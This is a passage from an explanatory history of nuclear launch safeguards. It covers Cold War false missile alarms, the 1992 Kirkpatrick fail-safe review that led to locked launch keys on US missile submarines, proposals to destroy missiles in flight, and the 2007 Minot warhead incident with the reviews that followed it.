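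The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes beyond the evidence in claiming that only Petrov's doubt stopped the Soviet Union from retaliating. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. His superiors and the political leaders would also have had to believe the report and order an attack. Most of the details come from interviews Petrov gave years later, and no Soviet inquiry is public. But he did prevent frightened leaders from receiving a false report with his endorsement, when they would have had only minutes to question it.

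On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. It was larger than their earlier rockets, and on radar it resembled a Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian officers had long worried that a single missile might explode high above the country and blind its radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated. After several minutes the operators could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

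Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Neither the radar nor the rocket had malfunctioned. Yeltsin said publicly the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Russia has not published an inquiry, so whether he seriously considered a nuclear launch is unknown.

### An exercise on the live screens

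On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles at one point, according to the National Security Archive. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded President Carter an explanation from Defense Secretary Harold Brown that a test scenario had got into the live warning display. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and its commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion.

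NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could also see some data directly from the sensors, and in less than a minute they noticed that it did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display. Brown reported that the threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes.

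Ten fighters still took off. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president or the defence secretary aboard. In a secret report written within two weeks, Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had a motive to play the incident down, but his report is better evidence than a magazine article written 40 years later.

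### Twos where there should have been zeros

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Another of Brown's memoranda to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), reports that the count quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

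NORAD's screen showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

Stopping the military response took longer. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

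A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the false warning. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in a device that prepared the messages for sending, and it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

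The same fault had put 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen for six seconds on 28 May. After the alarm of 3 June, engineers installed a program to catch the error. Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to see whether the fault would come back. It did, and the new program failed to catch it. NORAD was still connected to the other command posts during the test, so the fault caused another false alarm and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

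One famous story could be about either the 1979 or the 1980 alarm. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better, since a chip that wrote 2s among zeros could easily have produced it, and Odom monitored the conference call that night. But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November, so he may have combined the two alarms.

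### What the inquiries blamed

In May 1981, Congress received a second report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, from its auditors at the General Accounting Office. The report separated false alarms that NORAD could have prevented from those it could not. Some were unavoidable because no system could allow for every odd object that a radar might detect. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable because they came from poor procedures and from software that did not properly check outgoing warnings.

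GAO lists five threat assessment conferences, one more than Hart and Goldwater, because it includes the 6 June alarm. This looks like a mistake, since both Brown's memorandum and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, put the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

The two reports largely agree on the immediate faults, but they disagree about why NORAD's computers were so poor. Hart and Goldwater blamed federal purchasing rules, under which the Air Force bought missile-warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. An upgrade typically took five to seven years. Planners had conceived NORAD's then-current system in 1968, but it came into use only in 1979.

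GAO found no connection between the purchasing rules and either the delays or the false alarms. It blamed divided management and a 1970 decision requiring NORAD to use the military's standard command computers. These were not designed to process data as it arrived, and they had so little capacity that NORAD had to postpone 49 of its missile-warning requirements.

GAO's timetable supports its conclusion about the purchasing rules. Buying the computers took 34 months, which was normal, but the whole project was expected to take 155 months instead of the usual 64, so nearly all the delay came after the purchase. GAO did have some reason to favour the rules, since its report was for Representative Jack Brooks, after whom the purchasing law was named.

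The repairs dealt with the specific faults:

- NORAD built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.
- The messages that checked the lines no longer looked like attack warnings.
- New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- A new screen showed NORAD's officers what they were sending to the other command posts.
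- Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

The last change restored some of the independence that the system had lost by sending data through one computer. The exact instructions to commanders are still secret. In January 2025, the government released *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense progress report on the repairs, but withheld the passage on what commanders should do after a warning.

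GAO told Congress in 1985 that false alarms had not stopped, that NORAD and the other command posts still processed data differently, and that modern computers would not be ready before 1992.

### Did judgement prevent a war, or luck?

Hart and Goldwater were firm that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The machines produced false information, and people recognised that it was false. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber attacked. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the military could keep its bombers on the ground, instead of on airborne alert, only if crews got ready at the first sign of an attack. On this view, a few false starts were acceptable if they allowed the military to end the flights that had led to the crashes at Palomares and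 Thule.

The best evidence for this reading is that officers had good reasons for their doubts. In November 1979 and June 1980, they could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

But this check works only if the sensors are detecting no launches. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, pointed out that Soviet missile tests might have coincided with one of the false alarms. The launches near the Kuril Islands came less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, officers would have seen real launches on the satellite display and 200 missiles on another screen. Sagan also thought that commanders would have been more nervous during a political crisis, and the calculation above shows that they would have had some reason to be. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*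 similarly argues that errors may eventually occur together in a way that convinces the people in charge that an attack is real.

After the first alarm, Brown told Carter that the warning system was fundamentally sound. Seven months later, he wrote that the new alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still maintained that there was "no chance" of an irreversible step based on false computer data.

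The record cannot support such a strong claim. None of the five best-known false alarms led to a launch. If we treat them as five tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of a launch is below about 45 per cent per alarm. Counting all 147 conferences about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980 lowers that limit to about 2 per cent, but most of those conferences were probably easy cases, and they give little evidence of how people would act on a convincing false alarm in a crisis.

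Making officers more sceptical of warnings is also dangerous. Brown worried that after repeated false alarms somebody might ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the June data were false, and asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of false data. This is another example of the always/never dilemma, since a rule that makes officers wait for confirmation protects against mistaken use but delays the response to a real attack.

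American officers also could not control how the Soviet Union would interpret their precautions. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied dismissively. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department (1979), asked his colleagues whether a similar alarm on the Soviet side would worry them. He added that such alarms were not rare and that he was disturbed by the complacency about them. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and raise their own alert, which American sensors would then detect. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

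## What did the Kirkpatrick committee of 1992 examine and change?

In February 1990, Senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each review the safeguards on their nuclear weapons. He argued that the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch had not fallen along with the danger of deliberate war. His campaign led to the Kirkpatrick committee, formally the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction. The committee's best-documented result is that every American missile submarine has a safe that the crew can open only with a combination worked out from the launch order.

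### What Nunn wanted

In 1988 Nunn had asked the Pentagon to consider a small missile defence that could shoot down a few missiles fired by accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Seeks Safeguard Against Accidental Launches*, the Reagan administration was hostile to the idea because it feared losing money for its own, much larger missile defence programme. Such a defence would be needed only after another country's safeguards had failed, and in 1990 Nunn turned to the safeguards themselves.

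Nunn wanted the Pentagon to examine the existing protections in every service. The obvious gap was in the Navy, whose weapons still had no coded locks (permissive action links, or PALs). He told the Los Angeles Times that, as a first step, the Pentagon should overrule the services' objections to devices that could destroy or recall a missile after launch.

He also wanted President Bush to challenge the Soviet Union to do its own review. Many experts thought that Soviet weapons lacked adequate safety mechanisms, and some were in areas of nationalist and ethnic unrest. Nunn was willing to consider giving the Soviet Union American safety technology.

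The Air Force and the Navy replied that an enemy might learn how to trigger the destruct devices and destroy American missiles in flight. Nunn answered that a country trying to build a shield against missiles could surely build a secure radio link to its own missiles. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a failed shield leaves a country no worse off than before, but an enemy who broke into the link could destroy the country's missiles.

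Nunn preferred that the Pentagon run the review, with Congress overseeing it. He said that if the Pentagon refused, he would try to get enough Senate staff to do it himself.

### How the committee worked

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered the committee and chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, as its chair. Retired admiral Robert Long was her deputy. The committee probably began before 1992, since NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* places it in its research phase in November 1991. Captain Mel Lyman, a retired submarine officer who managed weapon safety work at the Applied Physics Laboratory, dated its creation to 1992 in an article for the Naval Submarine League.

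Three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction, assisted the committee. It also drew on five study groups, which covered policy and requirements, weapon systems, the command and control system, ways to destroy weapons remotely, and "positive control devices", a category that included coded locks. Remote destruction and coded locks were Nunn's most contentious ideas, and the services could not dismiss either simply by leaving it off the agenda.

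To keep its work independent, the committee heard briefings from experts outside government, used red teams to challenge its findings, and took account of dissent from the study groups' results. Because few outsiders can check the conclusions of a secret review, the official who receives them especially needs to know where the experts disagreed.

The committee had limited independence because Cheney ran the department under review, received the report and decided what to do about it. The three physicists of the Drell panel, who had reviewed weapon safety in 1990, reported to Congress and published most of their reasoning, so members of Congress could press the Pentagon to act. The Kirkpatrick committee had a much wider remit, but most of its findings and recommendations are still secret.

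The committee concluded that the threat of a massive surprise attack had almost disappeared and that the main danger was now the spread of nuclear weapons. This made new safeguards easier to accept, because a lock that slightly complicates retaliation weakens deterrence less when an enemy is unlikely to attack without warning.

### What is public and what is secret

The Pentagon includes the committee's final report in the OSD/JS FOIA Library's *Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Matters*, a list of documents it has released, but large parts of the text are blacked out. The committee's main questions are public, as are some of the options it considered:

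| Question | What is public | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the command system prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a valid order promptly? | The committee noted that the system and its oversight were complex, and investigated whether the system could respond effectively to change. Its detailed findings are secret. | The Pentagon clarified some procedures for emergency action messages. |
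| Should nuclear weapons at sea have coded control devices? | A working group considered electronic locks for all of them. | Missile submarines received a locked safe in 1997. |
| Should nuclear weapons carry devices to destroy them after launch? | The names of five options | None known |
| How can the United States reduce the risk of war with Russia and other countries? | A list of measures; the paragraph on China is entirely secret. | Some were already under way in 1992. |

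The first question is the always/never dilemma, which the committee's charter called "assure/assure-against". The term means assurance that an authorised order will work and that weapons will not be used without one.

The committee's proposals for Russia included direct communication between the two governments, timely warning of launches, an exchange of information about command structures, and a shared lexicon of command-and-control terms. It also suggested discussing the early deactivation of some forces. For other countries, it proposed agreements to consult after a nuclear incident and case-by-case transfers of American safety technology. Better launch warnings would have addressed a real danger, but only if they reached the radar crews, and Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket did not reach them.

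NTI mentions another review, which covered the Pentagon's safety and security policy and how well the American armed services and NATO carried it out, but reports no findings.

### Why the Navy had resisted locks

For years the Navy argued that a lock on its submarine missiles would be redundant because a launch was so complicated and involved so many people. According to Lyman, a launch before October 1997 would have gone as follows:

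1. The submarine received an emergency action message naming the forces, the targets and the time of the strike.
2. The crew compared a code in the message with a sealed code that two people jointly controlled on board. The two had to match exactly.
3. If the rest of the message decoded properly and made sense in the circumstances, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that he had orders to release nuclear weapons.
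4. The executive officer, the second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone circuit. The weapons crew had to hear both before preparing the missiles.

Crews used different words in exercises and test launches, so nobody could mistake a drill for the real thing.

The Navy's argument relies on the number of people who take part in a launch, but far fewer could check whether the order was genuine. According to Lyman, the weapons crew acted on the two announcements. If the captain, the executive officer and the few people who had handled the message agreed to deceive the others, or were deceived too, the rest of the crew might have carried out the launch in good faith. The number of people involved was therefore less reassuring than it looked, as with the two-person rule.

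### A key that the crew cannot reach

The committee recommended locking a critical part of each submarine's launch system in an onboard safe. The crew would receive the combination only when someone outside the submarine sent it with a launch order. Cheney told the Navy to comply. The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) announced that all American nuclear weapon systems, including submarines, should have coded control devices by 1997. President Clinton later made the committee's recommendation a presidential order.

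The Navy's Strategic Systems Programs office drew up a demanding list of conditions for the new system:

- Crews had to be able to test and maintain the weapons system in port and at sea, and to count its keys and components when a new captain took command.
- A submarine had to be able to fire a test missile while carrying missiles with nuclear warheads, and to jettison a missile in an emergency.
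- The system could not lengthen the emergency action message or change its format, delay a launch, or make the missiles less reliable.
- It had to work with both the Trident I and the Trident II, without affecting equipment that the United States shared with Britain.

The message had to stay short because a president under attack might have time to approve only one message, and that message would have to direct every part of the American response.

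The Navy chose to move the captain's key, which the crew needs for a launch, to a new safe. The key had previously been in the same safe as the sealed codes, under the control of two people on board. The new safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens the door, so the crew can still get the key if one lock jams. A team on shore sets the combination, and each half of the team knows only half of it.

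When a launch order arrives, the crew works out the safe's combination from a PAL value in the emergency action message, which therefore needs no new format. The crew does this during its other launch preparations, so opening the safe should not delay the launch. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, helped design the process. The exact method is secret.

Two locks protect against a mechanical fault, but if the shore team set both to the same wrong number, neither would open. Lyman reported that exercises and test launches during the first year had gone as designed, which is some evidence that the crew can get the key when it should.

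The Navy installed the safes in the summer of 1997 and brought the system fully into force on 1 October. NTI, relying on secondary sources, gives the completion date as 1996 or 1997. Lyman's date is more credible because he worked in the field and describes the installation in detail.

Lyman insisted that the safe was a form of use control but not a PAL, because it locks neither the missiles nor their warheads. If someone stole a warhead, the captain's key would be irrelevant, whereas a PAL would still be inside the weapon. The safe is also more modest than the electronic locks the committee's technology group had considered.

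Britain bought the Trident II but did not take part in the programme. In March 1995 Lord Kennet asked the British government whether its missiles would have coded control devices. According to Hansard (1995), Lord Henley replied that the government did not comment in detail on such arrangements.

### Did the committee fear a rogue crew?

In the 1995 film *Crimson Tide*, a submarine captain tries to launch his missiles and his executive officer leads a mutiny to stop him. A caption at the end suggested that new codes from 1997 would prevent such an event. Lyman wrote his article partly to correct that impression. He said the committee had examined the idea of a rogue submarine crew and found it "as fallacious now as it was during the Cold War".

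He gave two other reasons for the safe. With the Cold War over, the country could accept a slightly less ready submarine force in return for a lower risk of nuclear war. The combination would also give the captain a second sign that an order was genuine. A forger would need both the sealed code and the combination, which separate organisations produce and distribute by separate routes, and which are held together only at the top of the command system.

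Someone outside the submarine might try to forge an order. Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* reports that a Pentagon-led investigation in the 1990s found an unprotected electronic "back door" into the network that carried launch orders to submarines. The Navy was worried enough to overhaul the system. A second code would make a false message harder to pass off as real, though it would not close such a back door.

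Still, Lyman's second reason does not explain why the Navy needed a safe. If the only aim was to make the captain more confident in the order, the Navy could have put a second sealed code on board for the crew to compare with the message. A safe that the crew cannot open is useful mainly because it stops them from launching without the combination. That matters if the crew is disloyal, but also if a loyal crew mistakes an incomplete or garbled message for a valid order. The committee may have had the loyal crew in mind, which would fit Lyman's claim that it dismissed the possibility of a disloyal one.

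Lyman's account of the committee's reasoning is hard to check because so much of the report is secret, and he was defending a service in which he had spent his career. Whatever the committee thought of rogue crews, the safe obstructs them. There is no public information on how long it would resist a crew with tools and weeks at sea.

### Could a missile be destroyed in flight?

The idea of destroying missiles after launch predated the committee. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its weapons involved in an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to nuclear war. But American nuclear missiles had no equipment for doing this after launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University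 of Pennsylvania, pointed out that safety officers could already destroy missiles during tests. He searched military and contractors' archives and asked former senior officials but found no official study of the idea, so the committee's study group may have carried out the first.

In Frankel's scheme, satellites would detect the heat of an unexpected launch and alert a control centre. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for this, so each would carry a small transmitter that reported its launch after a delay, to avoid revealing where it came from. Only people with the authority to order a launch could declare one unauthorised, so the level of command that could fire a missile would also have to be the one that could destroy it. The centre would then send a coded signal through a satellite to the missile or its warhead.

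The radio equipment was not an obstacle. Frankel assumed a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth. An antenna that covers the whole visible Earth concentrates its power 158 times, and a small antenna on the warhead, able to receive from any direction, collects the signal over about eight square centimetres. For a signal 100 times as strong as the electrical noise in the receiver, the satellite must transmit

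(100 × 6.62 × 10⁻¹⁹ W × 2.22 × 10¹⁶ m²) ÷ (158 × 0.000796 m²) ≈ 12 watts

where the first power is the noise and the first area is that of a sphere reaching from the satellite to the missile. Twelve watts is about what a household LED bulb uses.

Convincing the threatened country that the warhead was harmless would be harder. Disarming it by radio would be the cheapest method, but that country would still see a missile coming and might fire back. Ordinary explosive could destroy the warhead, but an enemy might suspect that the explosion was staged. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead in space at very low yield, since satellites could confirm the explosion from its X-rays. Most governments would find it hard to order even a small nuclear explosion to prove that they had made a mistake.

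### Could an enemy steal the destruct code?

Frankel thought he could answer the services' main objection. A code of 32 ones and zeros has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepted 100 attempts before closing the circuit, an enemy guessing at random would have about one chance in 43 million.

The missile would need new codes from time to time, and an enemy might intercept them. Frankel proposed encrypting each code with a random key held only at the missile and the control centre. For example, the code might be 011010 and the key 110110. The missile compares them digit by digit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. The centre compares that result with the same key and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, provided nobody uses the key again.

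Encryption does not stop a spy from copying the codes at the control centre. Frankel suggested splitting the codes among several sites and adding a second signal to permanently switch off the destruct device once a president had irrevocably decided on war. Stolen codes would then be useless to an enemy.

This largely answers the objection, but in a surprise attack the switch-off signal would be another message to send in the few minutes available. If it did not arrive, the missiles would still be vulnerable to anyone with the stolen codes. The services could reasonably call this a new weakness in the system's ability to retaliate. Whether the weakness is worth accepting depends on how likely an unauthorised launch is compared with a theft of codes followed by a major war, and there is little evidence about either.

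Frankel also thought a destruct device would help under launch on warning, because a president who had fired on a false alarm would have about 20 more minutes to discover the mistake and destroy the missiles. But the other side would see hundreds of missiles approaching and would have to decide whether to fire before they arrived. The chance to cancel might also make a president more willing to launch. A destruct device therefore looks much more useful against one missile fired by a rogue crew than against a large attack ordered by mistake.

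### What happened to the destruct proposal

The committee's study group looked at destruct devices for long-range missiles on land and at sea and for cruise missiles, and later for short-range missiles and bombs. NTI lists the group's five options as passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source, but does not explain them. "Active destruct" presumably meant something like Frankel's signal. With "active enable", a missile would presumably disarm itself unless it received a signal to continue, just as the bombers of the 1950s turned back unless they received a "go" code.

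If the radio link failed for one missile in 20, active enable would waste 20 out of 400 properly launched missiles. Active destruct would waste none, but one unauthorised missile in 20 would reach its target.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they firmly opposed PALs and were very uncomfortable with destruct devices. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred destruct devices, which would leave the captain free to fire. The Navy ended up with a lock on the captain's key and, as far as the public record shows, no destruct devices.

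The committee's advice on self-destruct devices for nuclear missiles is not public, but the United States probably never installed them. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reported that Nunn was again proposing them, this time as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defence. In 2024 Andreasen still listed them among safeguards that the United States could adopt.

### Fifty steps or a handful?

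Andreasen writes that the committee "authorized more than 50 steps" to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, but he does not list them. The committee was advisory, so it could only recommend steps, which Cheney or his successors had to order. The number is plausible, because Andreasen joined the National Security Council staff in 1993, while the government was deciding what to do about the report, and a review with five study groups could easily have produced 50 recommendations. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the government later implemented improvements the committee had identified, but it does not say which ones either.

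The submarine safe is the only major change that public sources clearly trace to the committee. At least one public statement indicates that the Pentagon clarified its procedures for emergency action messages, but how much it changed them is unknown. The 1994 announcement also promised better coded locks for Minuteman missiles and B-52 bombers. These may have come from the committee or from the Pentagon's own nuclear policy review that year. It is also unclear whether the committee played any part in finding the back door in the Navy's network.

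Credit for the measures with Russia is just as uncertain. At least four of them appeared in a Pentagon paper of November 1991, while the committee was still at work. Either may have influenced the other, or both may have drawn on ideas that were already common.

Some of the dangers that had prompted Nunn's campaign shrank for other reasons. By 1994 the Navy no longer routinely deployed the nuclear cruise missiles that had worried experts in 1990, and the Pentagon had decided to end the option of carrying them on surface ships. The Pentagon also reported that since 1988 it had cut the number of people with access to nuclear weapons or their controls by 70 per cent, and the number of storage sites by more than 75 per cent. Those cuts came mostly from the end of the Cold War and probably did at least as much as any new lock to prevent unauthorised use.

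## What have American reviews found since 2007?

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with nuclear warheads in six of its cruise missiles. The crew believed all the missiles were inert. A bomber base had lost track of six warheads without noticing, though nothing exploded and nobody tried to use the weapons. Several reviews followed, and one in 2014 found that the Air Force's response to the flight had made some problems worse.

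### How six warheads left Minot

The Air Force was removing the warheads from cruise missiles at Minot and sending the missiles to Barksdale. Some went by B-52, which carries six missiles on a pylon under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by outside advisers to the Pentagon, traces the mistake to a late change of plan. Maintenance staff at Minot replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews worked from each day, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had removed the warheads from that pylon's missiles.

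A cruise missile looks the same from outside with or without a warhead, and the rules allowed Minot to store both kinds in one building. Staff therefore had to mark inert pylons clearly. They had once put placards on several sides of each pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007 they were using an 8-by-10-inch sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Board found no written directive describing the marking.

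Four groups should still have caught the mistake:

1. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to check every weapon inside before anybody did anything else. This should take about 45 minutes. To save time, crews had fallen into the habit of working in parallel, and the convoy crew was already hitching up the trailer during the check. The breakout crew missed the warheads.
2. The convoy crew had to verify what was in the missiles before towing them away, and did not.
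3. The aircraft's crew chief had to verify it again before accepting the missiles, and did not.
4. The aircrew had to check each missile on both pylons before accepting the load, and did not do so properly.

After the bomber landed at Barksdale and ground staff unloaded it, a convoy crew found the warheads by carrying out the required check, which nobody had done earlier.

The crews at Minot may have been careless because they thought the missiles were inert, but the same checklist applied whatever the missile carried. When the Defense Science Board interviewed other crews, it found wider confusion about the checklist's instruction to "verify" the payload. Some did not think this meant physically looking at it.

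The Air Force had also dropped a safeguard that might have made crews notice the warheads. Crews had once checked serial numbers and signed a formal document each time they handed a weapon over. The Air Force kept this practice for the warheads of land-based missiles, which regularly leave the base, but ended it for bomber weapons, which normally moved only within the base.

Four checks in a row give much less protection if each crew relies on the one before. Suppose a crew that checks properly misses a live warhead one time in 100. If all four crews checked properly, they would all miss it about one time in 100 million. If each of the last three crews relied on the previous crew's check half the time instead of looking, all four would miss it about one time in 800.

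### Why nobody above Minot noticed

The investigators belonged to the Board's permanent task force on nuclear surety, led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general. They included John Foster of the Drell panel and the weapons physicist Harold Agnew. They found that crews had simplified their procedures over many years without adequate review by anyone above the bomber wing. Inspectors had also missed the changes. A nuclear readiness inspection tested only part of a wing's work and sometimes required it to prepare just one aircraft.

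The task force blamed a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. In 1990 a four-star general ran the Strategic Air Command, and nuclear weapons were his main responsibility. By 2007 its successor, Strategic Command, had so many other missions that it had spread its nuclear work over 24 offices. The most senior officer there who dealt with nuclear matters every day held a rank equivalent to lieutenant colonel, and the counterpart on the Air Force's headquarters staff was a colonel.

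Bomber crews had also shifted their focus away from the nuclear mission. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on it. The course for new B-52 crews included only one nuclear simulator session and no nuclear training flights, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear missions. One experienced aircraft commander told the task force that "the nuclear mission is all about procedures", whereas the conventional mission was about results.

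Most of these changes made sense individually, because the bombers were in demand for conventional wars and the nuclear force had shrunk. But nearly every headquarters had made the same cut, apparently without considering what would happen if the others did too.

The Pentagon had received warnings before 2007. By 1995 there was a joint advisory committee of the kind the Drell panel had proposed. It could get warnings to senior leaders, as the panel had hoped, but could not make them act. The committee warned that experience with nuclear bombers would soon run out unless commanders deliberately renewed it. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 1998 that the responsible command had stopped nuclear readiness inspections for three years. Another task force found in 2006 that senior attention to managing nuclear weapons had been "minimal at best". According to the Defense Science Board,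 senior leaders appeared to receive these reports well but put very few of the recommendations into lasting effect.

The 2007 task force made 16 recommendations. It wanted the wing commander to approve every movement of a nuclear-capable missile out of the weapons storage area, crews to resume signing for the serial numbers, and live and inert missiles to be kept in separate buildings. It also wanted squadrons to take turns so that some B-52s were always assigned to the nuclear mission. Finally, it called for a new assistant secretary of defense for nuclear matters, a post similar to one the 2006 task force had requested.

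### The shipment to Taiwan

In March 2008, a few weeks after the Pentagon approved the release of the Minot report, officials discovered that the military had mistakenly shipped nuclear-related missile parts to Taiwan. Admiral Kirkland Donald led the inquiry. The parts were not weapons, so the immediate danger was smaller than on the Minot flight. But the mistake involved the supply system, which suggested that the trouble went beyond careless crews at one bomber base. The affair ended when the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff resigned.

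### How inspections displaced the mission

The Air Force responded to the two incidents with major reorganisation and many more inspections. Then missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and sailors at a Navy training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, cheated in their proficiency exams. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews in 2014. The Pentagon's internal assessment is secret, but the *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (Department of Defense, 2014), which the department received that June, is public. The review team visited 13 Navy and Air Force sites in the United States and three places in Europe.

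The Charleston exam was about running a reactor, not about weapons, but the reviewers thought the two cases had much in common. In both, an exam meant to show whether people could do a job had come to decide their careers. Sailors could not become chief petty officers in the nuclear force without the Charleston qualification. They studied after working 12-hour days, and some had bought houses there. Elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force, sailors said that if too many people passed a test, outsiders would conclude it was too easy. The questions became more obscure, and sailors had to memorise procedures they were never supposed to perform from memory.

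Missile officers had another reason to want high marks, because those who did well could become instructors, which reduced their alert duty from eight shifts a month to two. The reviewers said that none of this excused the cheating.

They saw the exams as part of a wider demand for what they called "micro-perfection", in which leaders expected no mistakes in any task, however minor, largely to avoid outside criticism. Each time something went wrong, a headquarters added a procedure to prevent a repeat. Nobody coordinated the resulting orders, so wing and submarine commanders received more than they could obey. According to the Department of Defense review, procedure had widely replaced both personal responsibility and the responsibility and authority of commanders.

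Inspections made this worse. An entire submarine or bomber wing could fail an inspection because of one person's mistake on a bad day and one inspector's judgement, even if the mistake was not clearly critical. Some inspectors marked crews down for breaking rules that were not in the manual, because they thought its author had meant something stricter. A failure brought more inspections, which left a tired and understaffed unit with less time to train. When briefing the reviewers on their mission, some units described their daily work in terms of what the inspectors would examine.

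The best example is the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. Commanders had added a great deal of paperwork so that inspectors would find no fault in anyone's file. The Pentagon then removed most of the unnecessary demands from its directive, but the reviewers found no commander who had told his staff to stop the old practices. Most admitted that the extra work protected them from inspectors but gave them no useful information about their people.

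Senior leaders in Washington had trouble seeing all this because they looked at the number of submarines on patrol, missiles on alert and bombers ready to fly. Crews kept those numbers up by giving up family time and training. Personnel records could show a unit as fully staffed when it was short of people qualified to do the work.

These findings rest mostly on conversations. The reviewers said they were as interested in perceptions as in facts, because beliefs drive behaviour. Their work is therefore strong evidence of what crews and commanders thought, but it does not measure how often preparing for an inspection delayed a repair or left a crew badly trained. The commanders' refusal to drop the extra paperwork is more convincing evidence than the general complaints, because it was an action and they admitted the reason for it.

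### Too little discipline, or too much?

The Minot investigators found that crews had ignored procedures, while independent reviewers seven years later found that crews were overburdened by them. These findings can both be true. The Department of Defense review called the tightening after 2007 "appropriate and necessary" and credited it with repairing broken processes, but also said that the Air Force's inspection culture had grown faster since then. Checking whether a missile contains a warhead protects against a serious accident, while keeping perfect personnel files mainly protects the commander. If an inspector can fail a wing for either, the commander has to take both equally seriously.

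The two problems may make each other worse, through what Peter Feaver called the paradox of control. Minot's crews had a 45-minute check that seemed pointless on most days, so they found a quicker way. More checks would give them more reason to look for shortcuts, unless somebody also removed the useless ones.

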